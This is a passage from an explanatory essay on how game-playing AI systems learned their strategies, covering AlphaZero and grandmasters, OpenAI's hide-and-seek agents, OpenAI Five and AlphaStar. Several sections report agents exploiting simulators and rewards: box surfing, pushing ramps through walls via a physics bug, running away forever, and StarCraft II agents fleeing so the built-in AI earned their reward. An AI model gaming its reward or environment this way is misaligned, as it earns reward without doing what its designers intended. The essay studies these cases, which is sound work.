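| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call the average gain statistically significant, but say a study this small is only a proof of concept. If grandmasters were equally likely to get better or worse at a concept, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time.

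The study also had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities, though they think the second is less likely to affect top players, who already search for hidden ideas. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts would have helped to tell these explanations apart. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero and only indirectly measure better chess.

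The grandmasters described some of the ideas as new and "not natural". Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero often combined familiar ideas in positions where doing so goes against human principles. If so, much of the novelty was in when AlphaZero departed from those principles.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) suggests that human concepts may only partly describe strong chess networks. The researchers studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations, though the deeper layers may simply discard information once they have used it to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues found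 a milder version of this pattern in AlphaZero, where Stockfish's measure of material became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps.

### Whether the moves were creative

Plaat recalls learning as a student that computers could never do anything new because they were deterministic. The joseki and the sacrifices are good evidence against that view, but calling the programs creative is a stronger claim. People usually base it on a few selected moves, and anyone who picks the most striking moves from the winner's games will find some that look inspired. Move 37 was one of 106 moves AlphaGo made in that game, and the ten games DeepMind published from the first match against Stockfish were all AlphaZero wins.

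Knowing the result of a game also affects how people judge its moves. Commentators first thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake, and only later admired it. If AlphaGo had lost, they might not have changed their minds.

In *what was so great about move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant objects that nobody can answer the question without first defining creativity. Another points out that professionals also sometimes break the rules, citing a game in which Lee Sedol deliberately played out a ladder that did not work, normally a beginner's mistake. The participants also discuss whether AlphaGo's extensive search makes the move less impressive. Search made the move easier to find, but AlphaGo still had to recognise that the resulting positions were good, an ability it learned in training.

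The case for emergence rests on what was in the reward, the data and the code, so this objection does not affect it. It is as strong for ordinary openings as for spectacular sacrifices. The claim about AlphaZero's style is more open to the objection, although Kramnik studied hundreds of games and Schut and colleagues chose their positions by a fixed procedure. A proper test would require judges to rate moves without knowing who had played them or who had won, which neither study did.

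## Tool use and physics exploits in hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues could follow much of what their hide-and-seek agents learned by watching them play, because the agents' behaviour takes less expertise to interpret than an original move in Go. Anyone can see what a hider is doing when it pushes a box into a doorway. The researchers identified six phases of strategy. Each phase after the first began when one team found a way to counter what the other was doing.

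### The play area

Each team has one to three agents. The play area contains two ramps, three to nine movable boxes, and walls and rooms that change each episode. At least three of the boxes are elongated, which makes them good barriers.

The agents are spheres. At every time step, an agent can push itself across the floor, turn, grab an object and lock an object. Grabbing ties the nearest object to the agent until the agent lets go. Grabbing and locking work only on objects close in front of the agent.

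Each agent receives the positions and speeds of objects and other agents as numbers, not images, and only for those in a 135-degree cone in front of it with nothing in the way. Its input also includes readings from 30 distance sensors pointing in all directions and the preparation time left. The same network controls the agents on both teams. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network, all six phases still appeared, but training took more episodes.

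### Six phases

At first, the hiders run away and the seekers chase them. If even one hider is visible, the whole team loses its reward, so running away becomes less effective as the seekers get better at chasing.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders begin to build forts. During the preparation phase, they push boxes together or against a wall, lock them and stay inside. They often divide the work, with each hider fetching its own box. The seekers can't unlock the boxes, so chasing no longer works.

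The seekers need another 75 million episodes to learn to use ramps. Once they can move, one of them drags a ramp to the fort, climbs it and jumps in. From then on, a fort is safe only if the seekers can't get a ramp to it.

The hiders learn *ramp defence* just 10 million episodes later. Before they build their fort, they drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. They already knew how to move and lock boxes, which may be why this took them so little time. (The timings are approximate. In a separate comparison of training settings, agents with the default settings reached ramp defence after 132 million episodes, not 110 million.)

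After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned *box surfing*. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, which it can still climb. It then jumps from the ramp onto the box and rides it across the floor to the fort. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last phase, because the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool.

The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their fort. This *surf defence* takes so long that teams of one or two hiders often can't finish before the seekers are released. Two hiders locked only 25% more boxes during the preparation phase than one did, and three locked 36% more. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned the strategy, so a new skill does not always show up as a higher reward.

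The timings are averages over three training runs. To track the phases, Baker and colleagues also measured how far the agents moved objects and how many they locked. Fort building is easy to see in these measurements because the hiders move and lock many more boxes during the preparation phase. Box surfing is hard to detect from the measurements alone because it only slightly increases box movement.

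The first four phases also appeared in a simpler play area with a fixed room in one corner. The agents could not lock ramps there, so the hiders pulled the ramp into the room and then blocked the doors with boxes. In one game, a hider fetched the ramp while its teammate dragged a box out of a corner and passed it over.

### Whether this is tool use

Biologists disagree about what counts as a tool. The most influential definition comes from the animal behaviour researcher Benjamin Beck. It says that an animal uses a tool when it uses an unattached object to change the form, position or condition of another object, another animal or itself more efficiently. The animal must hold or carry the tool during or just before use and be responsible for orienting it properly. St. Amant and Horton (2007) quote this definition in *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use* and propose another.

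St. Amant and Horton find the word "condition" too broad. A chimpanzee that puts on a lost hat has changed its own condition, but few people would call the hat a tool. In their definition, an animal uses a tool when it controls an object it can manipulate freely, aiming either to change something physically through a dynamic interaction, such as hitting or scraping, or to influence the flow of information between itself and its surroundings or other animals. This excludes merely arranging objects, as in building nests or stacking boxes to reach fruit.

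Applied to the hide-and-seek agents, the two definitions give different results:

| Behaviour | Beck | St. Amant and Horton |
|---|---|---|
| Building a fort | Unclear: the hiders carry the boxes, but may finish long before they need the fort | Unclear: the fort blocks the seekers' view, but it is a fixed arrangement of objects |
| Climbing a ramp | Yes: the seeker carries the ramp just before using it to change its own position | No: the seeker puts the ramp in place and then climbs it, as with stacked boxes |
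| Surfing on a box | Yes: the seeker holds the box while riding it | Yes: the seeker controls the box throughout, and the moving box carries it |
| Locking ramps away | No: the ramp is what the hiders move, not what they move something with | No, for the same reason |

The surfed box is the only clear case of tool use under both definitions, although the designers had not planned for it. Hiders in some training runs used a cruder strategy that also has a good claim to be tool use. They ran away while holding a box between themselves and the seekers. St. Amant and Horton count an orangutan that hides behind a detached branch as a tool user if it is holding the branch.

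Their definition also requires a goal, which an observer has to infer from behaviour. The table is based on the assumption that a surfing seeker is trying to get into the fort.

Even clear tool use is weak evidence of intelligence. A wasp that pounds the soil around its nest flat with a pebble is a tool user under both definitions. The agents' tool use is interesting because of how they learned it. Quanta Magazine points out that most recent studies had made tool use itself the goal, whereas these agents earned rewards only for hiding and finding.

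### Why box surfing is an exploit

An *exploit* is a strategy that earns reward through a feature of the environment, or a weakness of an opponent, that the designers did not intend to matter. Box surfing is an exploit and climbing a ramp is not, but both can earn the same reward. Suppose a seeker gets into the fort at step 150 and keeps a hider in sight until the episode ends at step 240. It receives −1 for each of the 54 steps between its release and its arrival, and +1 for each of the remaining 90, for a total of 36. The total is the same whether it arrived by ramp or by box, so training reinforces both.

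Both strategies also pass the three tests for emergence, but they differ in whether the designers expected them. The designers put ramps into the play area and were not surprised when seekers climbed them. According to Quanta Magazine, they had also predicted chasing and forts, but not surfing. OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

One might instead call a strategy an exploit if it would be impossible in the real world. Surfing would be. A person standing on a box can push it forwards only by pushing themselves backwards just as hard, so the two together don't get anywhere. In the simulation, the movement action applies a force F to the agent from outside, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. If the agent has grabbed the box beneath it, the two move together, and without friction their acceleration is

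a = F / (m_agent + m_box)

Locking is at least as unrealistic as surfing, since no real person can fix a box to the floor with a single action so that only their own team can release it. Yet nobody calls locking an exploit, because the designers included it deliberately.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes another exploit from an early version of the game in which the play area had no boundary. The hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. To stop this, the researchers added outer walls and the −10 penalty for going too far outside the play area.

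Hiders also learned to remove ramps permanently by pushing them into a corner of the play area at just the right angle. The ramps went through the wall, and the seekers could no longer reach them. This exploited a weakness in how MuJoCo, the physics simulator, handled contact between objects. Dharna and colleagues also call box surfing a simulator bug, but in the explanation they quote, OpenAI attributes it to how the agents move, which is part of the environment that OpenAI built.

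Dharna and colleagues distinguish exploiting an environment from exploiting a reward. An agent exploits a reward when it scores well without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. Surfing exploits the environment, because a surfing seeker does find the hiders. Dharna and colleagues say they could have classified the endless escape as either, since the hide-and-seek researchers changed both the reward and the environment to stop it.

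Dharna and colleagues also describe agents that were supposed to learn to fight small battles in StarCraft II. Instead, the agents learned to run out of the area in which the learning program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and played well enough to earn them a high reward. Dharna and colleagues count this as an environmental exploit because the developers fixed it by changing the boundary. They would have counted the same behaviour as an exploit of the reward if the developers had added a penalty instead, so the classification depends partly on the fix.

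The last two of the six phases depend on surfing, so without this exploit there would probably have been only four. Baker and colleagues think agents are unlikely to get beyond six phases in this environment, but hope that richer environments could lead to open-ended growth in complexity.

### What the phases depended on

Baker and colleagues varied less and less of the environment between episodes, keeping the batch size the same, to find out what the agents needed to progress.

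| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shape | Starting positions | Walls | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

With a single agent per team, no walls and random starting positions, the hiders did not build forts but ran away behind boxes.

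Baker and colleagues conclude that randomisation helps strategies to emerge, but their results only partly support this. As long as the walls varied, fixing the team size and the number and shape of the boxes made no difference to the number of phases. The number fell only when the researchers removed the walls, which changed more than the amount of variety. A wall can form one side of a fort, and a lone hider in an open space may not have time to build all the sides from boxes. A test with walls that stayed in the same place would have shown whether the number fell because there was less variety or because there were no walls to build against. The play area with the fixed room is similar to this test and produced four phases, though some of its rules were different.

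Smaller design choices also affected training, which needed far more episodes if the researchers changed the minimum number of elongated boxes or gave each agent its own lock instead of one shared with its team.

The agents also needed large batches. With the usual batch of 64,000 chunks of play, they reached ramp defence in 34 hours. With 32,000, they needed about as many episodes but more hours. The paper says that runs with 16,000 or fewer never converged. OpenAI's post says only that these runs did not reach ramp defence in the allotted number of episodes, so longer training might have helped.

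### Competition and curiosity

Perhaps the agents would have learned to use boxes and ramps without any opponents, just by exploring. Researchers can encourage exploration with *intrinsic motivation*, a reward for encountering something new. Baker and colleagues tested a simple form of it, in which the agent's reward for reaching a state S was

0.1 / √N(S)

where N(S) is the number of times it had been in that state. The first visit earned 0.1 and the hundredth only 0.01, so the agent had a reason to keep finding new states.

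The results depended on what the researchers counted as a state. When a state included only the boxes' positions, a single agent learned to find its way around and kept moving boxes. When it also included their rotation and speed, the agent moved them much less. When it included everything the agents could observe, one to three agents also moved boxes very little. So many of these detailed states are possible that an agent can earn the reward by finding new ones without doing anything useful. *Random network distillation*, a method designed for such cases, rewards an agent for reaching states in which one network is bad at predicting the output of another. It did only slightly better.

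OpenAI describes the agents trained with curiosity as moving objects around in a seemingly undirected way, whereas the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. Baker and colleagues argue that curiosity works in a complex environment only if someone first picks out the interesting features by hand, and that self-play doesn't need this step.

The comparison is fair but limited, because it rests largely on watching the agents. Baker and colleagues' figures measure how far agents and boxes moved, which is a poor guide to whether the movement had a purpose. Self-play also benefited from the designers' choice of a game in which barriers are valuable.

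### Shelters outside the game

Baker and colleagues also tested whether the agents could use their skills outside hide-and-seek. They designed five tasks for a single agent and trained three kinds of network on them: one from the hide-and-seek agents, one from curious agents and one starting from scratch. In the first two, they reset the final layer to random weights and kept the rest. If the agents had learned general skills, the hide-and-seek network should have needed much less training than the others.

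| Test | Task | Result of the hide-and-seek network |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both others |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an unknown order, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both others |
| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both others |
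| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than the curious network |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | As good in the end as the network trained from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

For object counting, the researchers left the networks themselves unchanged and trained only a small addition that read the answer from the network's memory.

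The shelter result is the most surprising because the hiders had built forts in millions of episodes, yet this gave them no advantage when they had to put the same kinds of boxes around a cylinder. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills are entangled, which makes it hard to separate one out and reuse it elsewhere through further training. On this view, the three better results came from reusing what the network had learned about perceiving its surroundings, rather than skills such as building. They did not test this explanation directly.

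Tests of networks from each of the six phases fit this explanation quite well. Performance on the lock-and-return task, which needs memory and navigation, rose from phase to phase and was 20% better in the sixth than in the first. On the two building tasks, a network from the first phase, before the agents had used any tools, did about as well as later ones. The agents counted best in the first phase and then lost this ability.

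The hiders' ability to build forts is narrower than it appears. They can build forts in the game they trained in and cope with modest changes to it. Without further training, their reward fell only gradually when there were four to six hiders instead of at most three, or three or four ramps instead of two. But the ability did not carry over to a different task with the same materials.

The shelter test may underestimate what the agents had learned. The researchers replaced the layer that turns the network's internal state into actions, so the network had to relearn how to act. They also set all inputs about the preparation phase to zero. If zero meant the same as it did in the game, the input indicated that no time was left for building. A better test might have kept the original action layer, left the preparation clock running, and put the cylinder where a teammate would normally be.

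### Hide-and-seek with a pretrained model

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) returned to the game with agents that used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, instead of starting from random weights. This version had one hider and one seeker, and the hider prepared the play area before the seeker's turn. The agents saw only computer-generated first-person images and acted by writing short Python programs. The model's weights did not change, but after each round of five games the agents reviewed what had gone wrong and wrote down lessons for the next round.

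Hiders built a shelter by the fourth round, or within about 20 games, and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by the tenth, or within about 50. When one seeker jumped and fell short, it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. Chi and colleagues compare these figures with the 25 million and 100 million episodes needed in 2019, but warn that the ratio does not measure how efficiently the two systems learn. GPT-6 Astra already knew about objects and tools from its training data, and mainly had to learn to apply this knowledge.

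The comparison is even less direct if that data included descriptions of the 2019 experiment, which is likely because OpenAI published the experiment's strategies online. The new agents' shelters and ramps therefore fail the data test for emergence, or at least can't be shown to pass it. They do suggest that general knowledge of what a ramp is for can replace a lot of trial and error.

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained simulated drones to race each other with a sparse reward for winning. The drones learned to fly at their physical limits and to overtake and block opponents. When the researchers flew real drones with the same policies, these transferred more reliably than policies trained alone with a reward for progress along the course, even though both kinds had trained in the same simulator.

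A real flight is a good check for physics exploits, because a trick that relies on a simulator error will fail on a real drone. But the drones' task stayed the same, while the hiders in the shelter test had to use an old skill for a new purpose.

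## Tactics in Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and what the added signals contributed

Professional players admired the tactics of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, but it is harder to tell where these tactics came from than where box surfing did, because OpenAI Five had 20 rewards besides the one for winning and AlphaStar had learned from human games. Researchers can check whether an added signal directly encouraged a particular tactic. They can also retrain a system without the added signals, which is called an *ablation*, and see what it still learns. OpenAI and DeepMind both ran ablations and got very different results.

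### How OpenAI Five learned to fight

OpenAI (2018) describes how an early version developed from random weights. In the first games, the heroes wandered aimlessly. After several hours of training, they learned to spread out over the lanes and collect gold from *creeps*, the computer-controlled soldiers that march towards each base. After several days, they moved between lanes to help each other and tried to steal bonuses from the opponents' side of the map. Later, all five learned to advance on a tower together.

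This version relied heavily on group fights. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it often won in under 20 minutes if it got ahead early, but if it fell behind, it could not recover and lost slowly. Its August 2018 matches roughly fit this description, with three wins in 17 to 25 minutes and five losses in 36 to 52.

With more training, OpenAI Five learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind. In October, it won two games of more than 48 minutes, though against a different team. The final version played much like people in many respects, with a few differences:

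- It moved heroes back and forth across the map much more often.
- It attacked with heroes that were low on health when a person would usually have been cautious.
- It used up items and powerful abilities readily, while people tend to save them for a better opportunity.

OpenAI warns that this style is hard to analyse rigorously and that the shaped reward probably influenced it. OpenAI did not test the tactics one by one, but the published reward weights show which of them the shaped reward encouraged.

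### What the reward weights explain

The professional commentator Blitz judged that the early version was about as good as the median player at collecting gold from creeps, but it prioritised towers as professionals often do. OpenAI took this as a sign that the system planned far ahead, because heroes who group up to attack a tower give up gold in the meantime.

Destroying an outermost tower earned each hero a separate reward of 2.25, equal to the reward for gaining 375 gold. Two thirds of it came gradually as the tower lost health, so an agent could prefer towers to gold without looking far ahead.

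Blitz also said the team felt like "five selfless players". Team spirit, the setting that shares rewards among teammates, directly encouraged selflessness, but the heroes still had to learn how to set up an ambush and when to join a fight. Their teamwork also did not depend entirely on playing with copies of themselves. When OpenAI later let people control some of the heroes, the others cooperated surprisingly well without any training for it, and testers said they felt supported.

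The reward had less direct influence on how the team divided its gold. The early version gave a lot of gold and experience to support heroes, who usually have the lowest priority. Later, OpenAI Five concentrated resources in its strongest heroes, as people do. Each unit of gold earned the same reward whichever hero collected it, and with full team spirit all five shared that reward equally. The shift must therefore have increased the team's reward through its effects, such as winning more fights. Because those effects included more gold and more towers as well as more victories, the shift can't be attributed to the win reward alone.

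OpenAI Five also repeatedly gave up its *safe lane*, the lane easiest for a team to defend, to take control of the opponents' safe lane. Blitz said he had learned this tactic only after eight years of play, from a professional team. The reward had no term for this tactic. However, OpenAI subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's own, so depriving every opponent of 100 gold was worth as much as earning 100 gold for every teammate. This made trading lanes attractive even before the trade affected who won.

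The three differences from human play are also hard to credit to winning alone:

The reward did not directly favour moving across the map, and the lane penalty discouraged it for part of each training game. But the random lane assignments gave every hero practice in every lane, which may have made switching lanes easier.

In Dota 2, a hero lost reward as it lost health, and another 1 when it died. A hero that died from full health lost 3 in total, while one already down to a quarter of its health had only about 1.9 left to lose. This may have contributed to the heroes' willingness to attack at low health, though they still had to learn when such an attack would work.

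The reward signals gave the agent reasons both to save resources and to use them quickly. Most abilities use mana, and spending all of it lowered a hero's reward by 0.75, which favoured saving it. But discounting future rewards and scaling down most rewards as the game went on made early gains worth more. This gave the agent a reason to act early that a person who cares only about winning does not have.

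The weights show that the reward could have encouraged a tactic, but not whether the agent needed that encouragement to learn it. For example, OpenAI had used a special reward to teach a one-on-one agent *creep blocking*, in which a hero stands in the way of its own creeps to slow them down, so that the fighting takes place closer to its own tower. A two-on-two agent, left training while a team member was on holiday, later learned creep blocking without that reward.

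### Dota 2 with only a result

OpenAI first tried using only a win-loss reward in one-on-one games. The agent learned about ten times more slowly than usual and stopped improving for a while partway through training. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, about the level of a semi-professional, compared with 90 for the best agent with a shaped reward.

The five-on-five game is a harder test, because a single result has to train all five heroes over a much longer game. OpenAI removed every reward except the result and lengthened the horizon from 180 seconds to an hour. These are the ratings on the five-on-five scale, which is separate from the one-on-one scale:

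| Player | TrueSkill |
|---|---|
| Random play | 0 |
| Hand-written program | about 100 to 105 |
| Agent trained on wins and losses alone | 155 |
| Version of OpenAI Five that beat Team OG | 254 |

A difference of about 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% win rate for the stronger player. The win-loss agent was six steps of this size above the hand-written program, which could defeat beginners but not amateurs. The version that beat the champions was another twelve steps above the win-loss agent.

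The win-loss agent needed far more experience than one with the shaped reward. OpenAI watched its games and found that it played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. One would expect this if value estimates spread backwards from the result, since the last fights are closest to it. The win-loss reward also favored cooperation, because all five heroes won or lost together.

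The experiment shows that the other rewards were not necessary for basic competence or coordinated fighting, but not that OpenAI Five could have beaten Team OG without them or that the win-loss agent would have developed the same style. The gap between 155 and 254 also does not measure what the shaped reward contributed. OpenAI ran its small experiments with batches one eighth the size of those in its smallest full-scale run, usually for about a week, while OpenAI Five trained for ten months. With the same long training, the win-loss agent might have improved a great deal or got stuck.

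OpenAI's Dota 2 agent also had help beyond its reward. Scripts still bought its items and chose which abilities to improve, and OpenAI varied the starting conditions to help it explore.

### AlphaStar's changing armies

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the strategies of a preliminary version, which trained for 14 days in an early form of the league. At first, the agents favoured risky early attacks, for instance with cannons or Dark Templars, which are invisible to most units. These later gave way to other strategies, such as building more workers than a base would normally have, to strengthen the economy, or sacrificing two Oracles, a kind of aircraft, to disrupt the opponent's workers. DeepMind compares this change to how human players have discovered new strategies and learned to defeat old ones since the game's release.

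The win reward and the changing opponents probably determined which strategies survived in the league, but they did not necessarily produce those strategies. The agents started by imitating human players, who also use early cannon attacks. DeepMind also rewarded some agents for building more of a particular unit, so the agents did not necessarily discover a change in the mix of units by trying to win.

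In the final version, the specialist agents called exploiters quickly tried out different combinations of units, while the main agents' armies changed less. Exploiters were trained to beat particular opponents, but their surprise attacks can't clearly be attributed to the win reward alone. The main exploiters kept restarting from the imitation policy, so their search for weaknesses began with human play.

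Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 test opponents to check whether the main agents could handle strategies from outside the league. Each opponent followed a strategy that the researchers had picked from human games, such as an early cannon attack or early aircraft. The main agents improved steadily against these opponents, which suggests that they were learning to handle a range of strategies, not just those of their training partners.

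Two professionals played the preliminary version in December 2018, and each lost 5–0. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who was not playing his usual race, said that the system "takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head". Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz was impressed by its advanced moves and surprised by its "very human style of gameplay". Both comments are consistent with a system that learned from human play and then departed from it.

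This version could see all visible units without moving a camera and had looser limits on its actions. Wünsch said the later, more restricted version's control was excellent and precise but did not feel superhuman. He was by then a co-author of the paper, so his opinion was not independent.

The limit on actions may have helped AlphaStar learn strategy. When Vinyals and colleagues raised the limit in an experiment, the agent got worse. They suggest it may have focused more on refining its control of individual units than on learning different strategies.

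### Why aircraft are hard to discover

A win-loss reward can steer an agent away from a good strategy that it has not yet learned to carry out. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft II agent that has learned to fight with ground units and does worse when it builds aircraft it cannot yet use well.

Suppose an agent wins 50% of its games with ground units and only 20% with aircraft, although it would win 60% with aircraft if it had more practice. It currently builds aircraft in 10% of its games. Its average chance of winning is

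0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47

so the advantage of choosing aircraft is 0.2 − 0.47, or −0.27, and training makes this choice less likely. Once the agent builds aircraft in only one game in a thousand, it gets hardly any practice. If it needs 10,000 games with aircraft to become good at them, it will have to play 10 million games in total, and the share with aircraft keeps falling in the meantime.

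The human data helped with this problem. After learning to imitate human play, AlphaStar could already build every unit in the game. The penalty for departing from human play then made it slower to abandon strategies that were not yet working. When AlphaStar had to follow a human strategy that included aircraft, it could also earn a pseudo-reward for building them, even in a game it lost.

OpenAI ran into the same problem in Dota 2. When it handed control of a new action from a script to the network, the agent sometimes quickly learned never to use it, so it never found the few situations where the action helped. Another example was Roshan, a powerful monster that guards one spot on the map. Roshan always killed the heroes early in training, so by the time they were strong enough to beat it, the agent had learned to stay away.

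OpenAI dealt with this without using human games. It randomized Roshan's health between zero and the full value, so even weak heroes sometimes met a Roshan they could kill. It also introduced some new actions gradually, going from none of the training games to all of them. One of these was *buyback*, which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero immediately. When OpenAI introduced buyback all at once, the network used it worse than the script had. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both teams misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped.

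Random health and gradual introduction give the agent practice without showing it what to do. They still depend on human knowledge, because someone has to notice that the agent is avoiding something useful.

### StarCraft II without human games

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much the human data contributed by adding it back one use at a time:

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None: reinforcement learning from random weights | 149 |
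| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for departing from imitation | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts has a rating of 0, the game's built-in Very Easy opponent has 418, and its Elite opponent has 603. The agent without human data has a rating of 149, so it would be expected to score only about two thirds of the points against the program that never acts. To beat that program, the agent must still find and destroy all its buildings. Against the Very Easy opponent, the agent would be expected to score no more than about a quarter of the points.

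Imitation alone accounts for the largest step. Reinforcement learning from this human starting point added only 84 points until the researchers also penalised the agent for moving away from human play, which added another 380. Without the penalty, the agent probably abandoned many human strategies before it had learned to use them well, and then lost to varied opponents. The order of these additions matters, because the penalty might have added more or less if the researchers had introduced the human strategies first.

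The win reward still made a large difference when AlphaStar also learned from human data. With all the human data, reinforcement learning raised its rating by 604 points over imitation alone. In the full-scale league, reinforcement learning moved AlphaStar from above 84% of ranked human players to above 99.8%.

The experiment does not prove that a program can't learn StarCraft II from wins and losses alone. It used one map and one race, without exploiters, and stopped after 10 billion steps. At the speed of the full system, an agent would complete those steps in a little over two days, whereas the final AlphaStar trained for 44 days. An agent that had barely started to win by then might have improved with more training.

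### Why the two games gave different results

The two experiments used different rating scales, so their exact numbers are not comparable. But different scales cannot explain a gap as large as the one between a competent Dota agent and a StarCraft agent that could hardly beat an idle opponent.

The Dota agent probably trained on more time steps than AlphaStar but fewer finished games. A later full-scale run of OpenAI's system processed about 1.7 trillion time steps in 42 days, so a week at one eighth of that scale comes to about 35 billion steps, or 1.75 million games of 20,000 steps. AlphaStar observed the game about every 0.37 seconds, or roughly 1,600 times in a ten-minute game, so ten billion steps would be about 6 million games. These estimates are rough, partly because untrained agents may play much longer games.

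An agent learns little from wins and losses that hardly depend on its actions. In Dota 2, both teams get a constant supply of creeps, which attack enemy buildings on their own. In the first game against Team OG, creeps finished off a tower after the human team had chased OpenAI Five's heroes away. Even clumsy heroes can give their side's creeps an advantage, so an untrained agent's actions have a reasonable chance of affecting the result.

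Unlike a Dota 2 player, a StarCraft player isn't given an army. They have to gather resources, put up the right buildings in the right order, train soldiers, find the enemy and destroy every building. An agent that skips any of this can't win. It also has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each time step, vastly more than in Dota 2. Two players acting at random will therefore rarely produce a win they can learn from, which is probably the main reason for the difference.

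OpenAI also made long-range decisions easier by scripting them. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* contrasts OpenAI Five, which had a script for buying items, with AlphaStar, which learned similar decisions, such as what to build and when, with the help of statistics from human games. The Dota agent trained without a shaped reward still had its script, but the StarCraft agent trained without human data learned these decisions without those statistics.

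The researchers' choices may also have widened the gap. OpenAI lengthened the time horizon to suit a reward that came only at the end. DeepMind had chosen the parts of AlphaStar's network for how well they imitated people, and other designs might have suited learning from scratch better. Nobody has separated these explanations, for example by training a StarCraft agent with a scripted build order but no human games.

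### Training with fewer human games

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a StarCraft II agent trained with 309,571 human games, about a third as many as AlphaStar used. The training ran on 288 graphics processors, far less computing power than DeepMind had.

The saving in human data is smaller than it looks because TStarBot-X played only Zerg, one of the three races, and only against Zerg. AlphaStar's human games covered all six pairings of races. If those games were evenly divided, only about 162,000 were between two Zerg players, so TStarBot-X may have had more human examples of that matchup than AlphaStar did.

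Han and colleagues first set up a league like AlphaStar's. The agent improved, but after five days the strategies in the league were still too similar. They then trained the imitation policy further on six smaller collections of human games, each featuring particular units or strategies, and used the six resulting policies as starting points for new exploiters. They also added hand-written rules for a few critical situations, because the main agent would otherwise have taken a long time to find a robust policy.

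The new league produced much more variety. After five days of training, the main agent beat the game's strongest built-in opponent. It later won 5–0 and 4–1 against two players in the Master league, just below Grandmaster, although neither specialised in Zerg. With less computing power, Han and colleagues relied more on human guidance, since they had to choose which strategies the agents should explore.

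The Generals.io agent, by contrast, needed no human games, and starting its training with the two generals close together made the first wins easier. A similar approach in StarCraft II might start agents with a finished army next to a nearly destroyed enemy base, then gradually take away these advantages, but the agents would still have to discover aircraft.

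## What changes in play when the reward or the rules change

Dota 2 and StarCraft II differ in so many ways that a comparison between them can't show how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its reward and how much from its environment. A better test changes one and leaves the other alone. If the reward depends only on how a game ends, the return an agent can expect is

expected return = Σ P(outcome) × r(outcome)

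where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The reward supplies r, which determines which outcomes are preferred and by how much. The rules and the opponent determine P, the probability of each outcome for a given way of playing, and therefore which moves are good means to the preferred outcomes.

### The same reward under new rules

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and nine variants, with the same reward and training settings each time. Each trained version then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. To estimate what the pieces were worth, the researchers took the same kind of formula that McGrath and colleagues used and fitted it to the results of the faster games.

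Two of the variants restrict castling, a move that takes the king to safety. Another changes the rule for stalemate, which is normally a draw. Stalemate occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. The table gives piece values in pawns.

| Variant | Change to the rules | Draws (1 second) | Draws (1 minute) | Knight | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 88.2% | 97.9% | 3.05 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
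| No-castling | No castling | 84.4% | 96.8% | 2.97 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No-castling (10) | No castling in the first 10 moves | 90.0% | 98.5% | 3.14 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 88.9% | 98.8% | 2.95 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate=win | Forcing stalemate wins | 86.1% | 97.1% | 2.95 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Torpedo | Pawns can move two squares from anywhere | 71.9% | 89.4% | 2.25 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
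| Semi-torpedo | Pawns can also move two squares from the third rank | 81.0% | 96.4% | 2.72 | 4.69 | 8.3 |
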